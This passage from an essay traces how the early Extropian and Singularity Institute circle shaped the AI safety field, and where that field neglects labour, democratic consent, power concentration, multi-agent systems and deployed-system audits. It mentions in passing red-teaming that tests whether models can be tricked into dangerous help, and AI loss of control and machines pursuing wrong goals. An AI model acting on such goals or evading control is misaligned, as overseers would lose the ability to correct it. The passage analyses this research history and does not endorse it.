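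The circle is not the only source of this ranking. Geoffrey Hinton, who came to the subject through his own research on neural networks, said that machines replacing humanity was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. The division between safety and ethics is also partly a division of labour. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the way safety researchers and organisations talk about their field does not fit a simple definition that counts any project aiming to prevent or reduce harm from AI as safety research.

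The division causes problems when a safety method does harm. Several studies have found that toxic-language filters and training meant to make models behave well work badly for speakers of African American English. These studies appeared as ethics research, although they describe a failure of safety technology. Most AI companies' safety policies set no level of discrimination at which the company must act. Silva and Oduro name NVIDIA and Cohere as exceptions.

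### Labour and inequality

*Engines of Creation* did discuss what happens when machines replace workers. Drexler feared that rulers who no longer needed their people could discard them. But he and Gubrud treated work mainly as a source of political power, and wrote much less about wages or who would own the machines. Most Extropians trusted markets to deal with those questions.

Neither man could easily have predicted how companies would build AI. Yudkowsky's seed AI needed a few brilliant programmers, whereas modern systems also need huge numbers of people to label data. Gebru and Torres cite Kenyan workers who earned as little as $1.32 an hour labeling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters. The workers said the job had left them mentally scarred. Gebru and Torres also describe Lesan AI, a company that translates Ethiopian languages. Investors abandoned it because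 they thought OpenAI and Meta had made it obsolete, although the large models perform poorly in those languages.

The circle's politics cannot fully explain this gap, since ethics researchers rarely study labour either. Labour was the main subject of 58 of their 4,226 papers, or 1.4%. Computer science conferences may be a poor place to look for research on wages, which economists and sociologists publish elsewhere.

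### Concentrated power and consent

The circle worried about concentrated power from the beginning. Drexler and Gubrud wrote about governments with obedient machines, and in 2002 Bostrom's list of possible disasters included a small group using superintelligence to impose its values. But the circle often proposed putting the power in better hands, such as those of a group of democracies or the designers of a friendly AI. Billy Brown objected to giving any single being unlimited power, and Hibbard warned that corporations and governments would own the machines, but neither of them changed the Singularity Institute's plans.

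Yudkowsky had an answer to Brown, but less reason to overlook companies. He expected a small team to build the first powerful AI, so he did not plan for a handful of firms with enormous computers. Researchers who depend on these firms now also have a commercial reason to avoid criticising their power, whether or not they know of the Extropians. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff checked research for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people took on.

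Of the alleged omissions, the lack of interest in democratic consent is the easiest to trace to the circle. In 1997 Yudkowsky proposed secretly putting machines into everybody's body, and two years later he planned to move his project abroad if governments tried to regulate it. Hibbard asked for a public movement and democratic control but did not persuade the Institute. Foresight was more moderate, but it too preferred voluntary rules and feared that public alarm would lead to a ban.

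Another explanation is the belief that the Singularity would happen too fast for a vote. But that is a reason to ask people earlier, and the Institute had years to do so. Attitudes have since changed somewhat. The ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want would need many governments to agree, and Häggström wants a majority of the public to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. But Silva and Oduro point out that companies still write their safety policies internally, without any public decision about how much risk is acceptable.

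### Misuse and interacting systems

The shared culture always included concern about misuse. Drexler wrote in 1990 that the problem was abuse and not accidents, and Bostrom ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology above every other cause of extinction. With AI, the emphasis moved to machines that pursue the wrong goals by themselves, and *Concrete Problems* was explicitly about accidents. Misuse is central again now that people can use AI to do harm. Red-teaming, much of which tests whether someone can trick a model into helping with something dangerous, is the second-largest subject in safety research. Companies' safety policies mostly deal with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. They largely leave out harm that governments and companies do openly with AI.

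Members of the circle also raised the problem of many interacting systems early and repeatedly. Gubrud imagined rival armies of machines, Brown wanted a community of equals, and Hanson expected many AI projects to grow together. Bostrom's 2002 list of existential disasters included competition that slowly eliminates everything valuable. The Singularity Institute considered a future with many systems but rejected it and concentrated on a single self-improving agent, because Yudkowsky expected one project to leave all the others behind.

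Only 19 of the 2,182 safety papers are mainly about several interacting systems. Yudkowsky's prediction may have contributed to this. But studying one model also costs much less than studying a large group, and until recently researchers had few capable agents to study in groups. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh did find some work on cooperation between learning agents, but it comes from reinforcement learning research, and the circle had little influence on it.

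### Trained systems

The circle's early plans had little to do with systems that learn from examples. Yudkowsky took EURISKO as his model and expected insight into the design of minds to matter most. The circle could in principle have considered learning systems, since Good's 1959 paper was about perceptrons, an early kind of neural network. But before about 2012 no trained system was capable enough to raise most of the problems that interested the circle, so there was little to study. This only partly excuses the omission, because MIRI kept working mainly on mathematics for several years after neural networks began to succeed and did not announce its machine learning agenda until 2016.

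Researchers have since corrected this omission more thoroughly than any other. Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training, which all involve experiments on trained models, account for 72% of the safety papers that Silva and Oduro counted. But only 0.8% of safety papers use evidence from deployed systems and 0.4% use audits, compared with nearly 5% of ethics papers in each case. Outside researchers have trouble gathering such evidence because the companies that run the most advanced models decide who can examine them.
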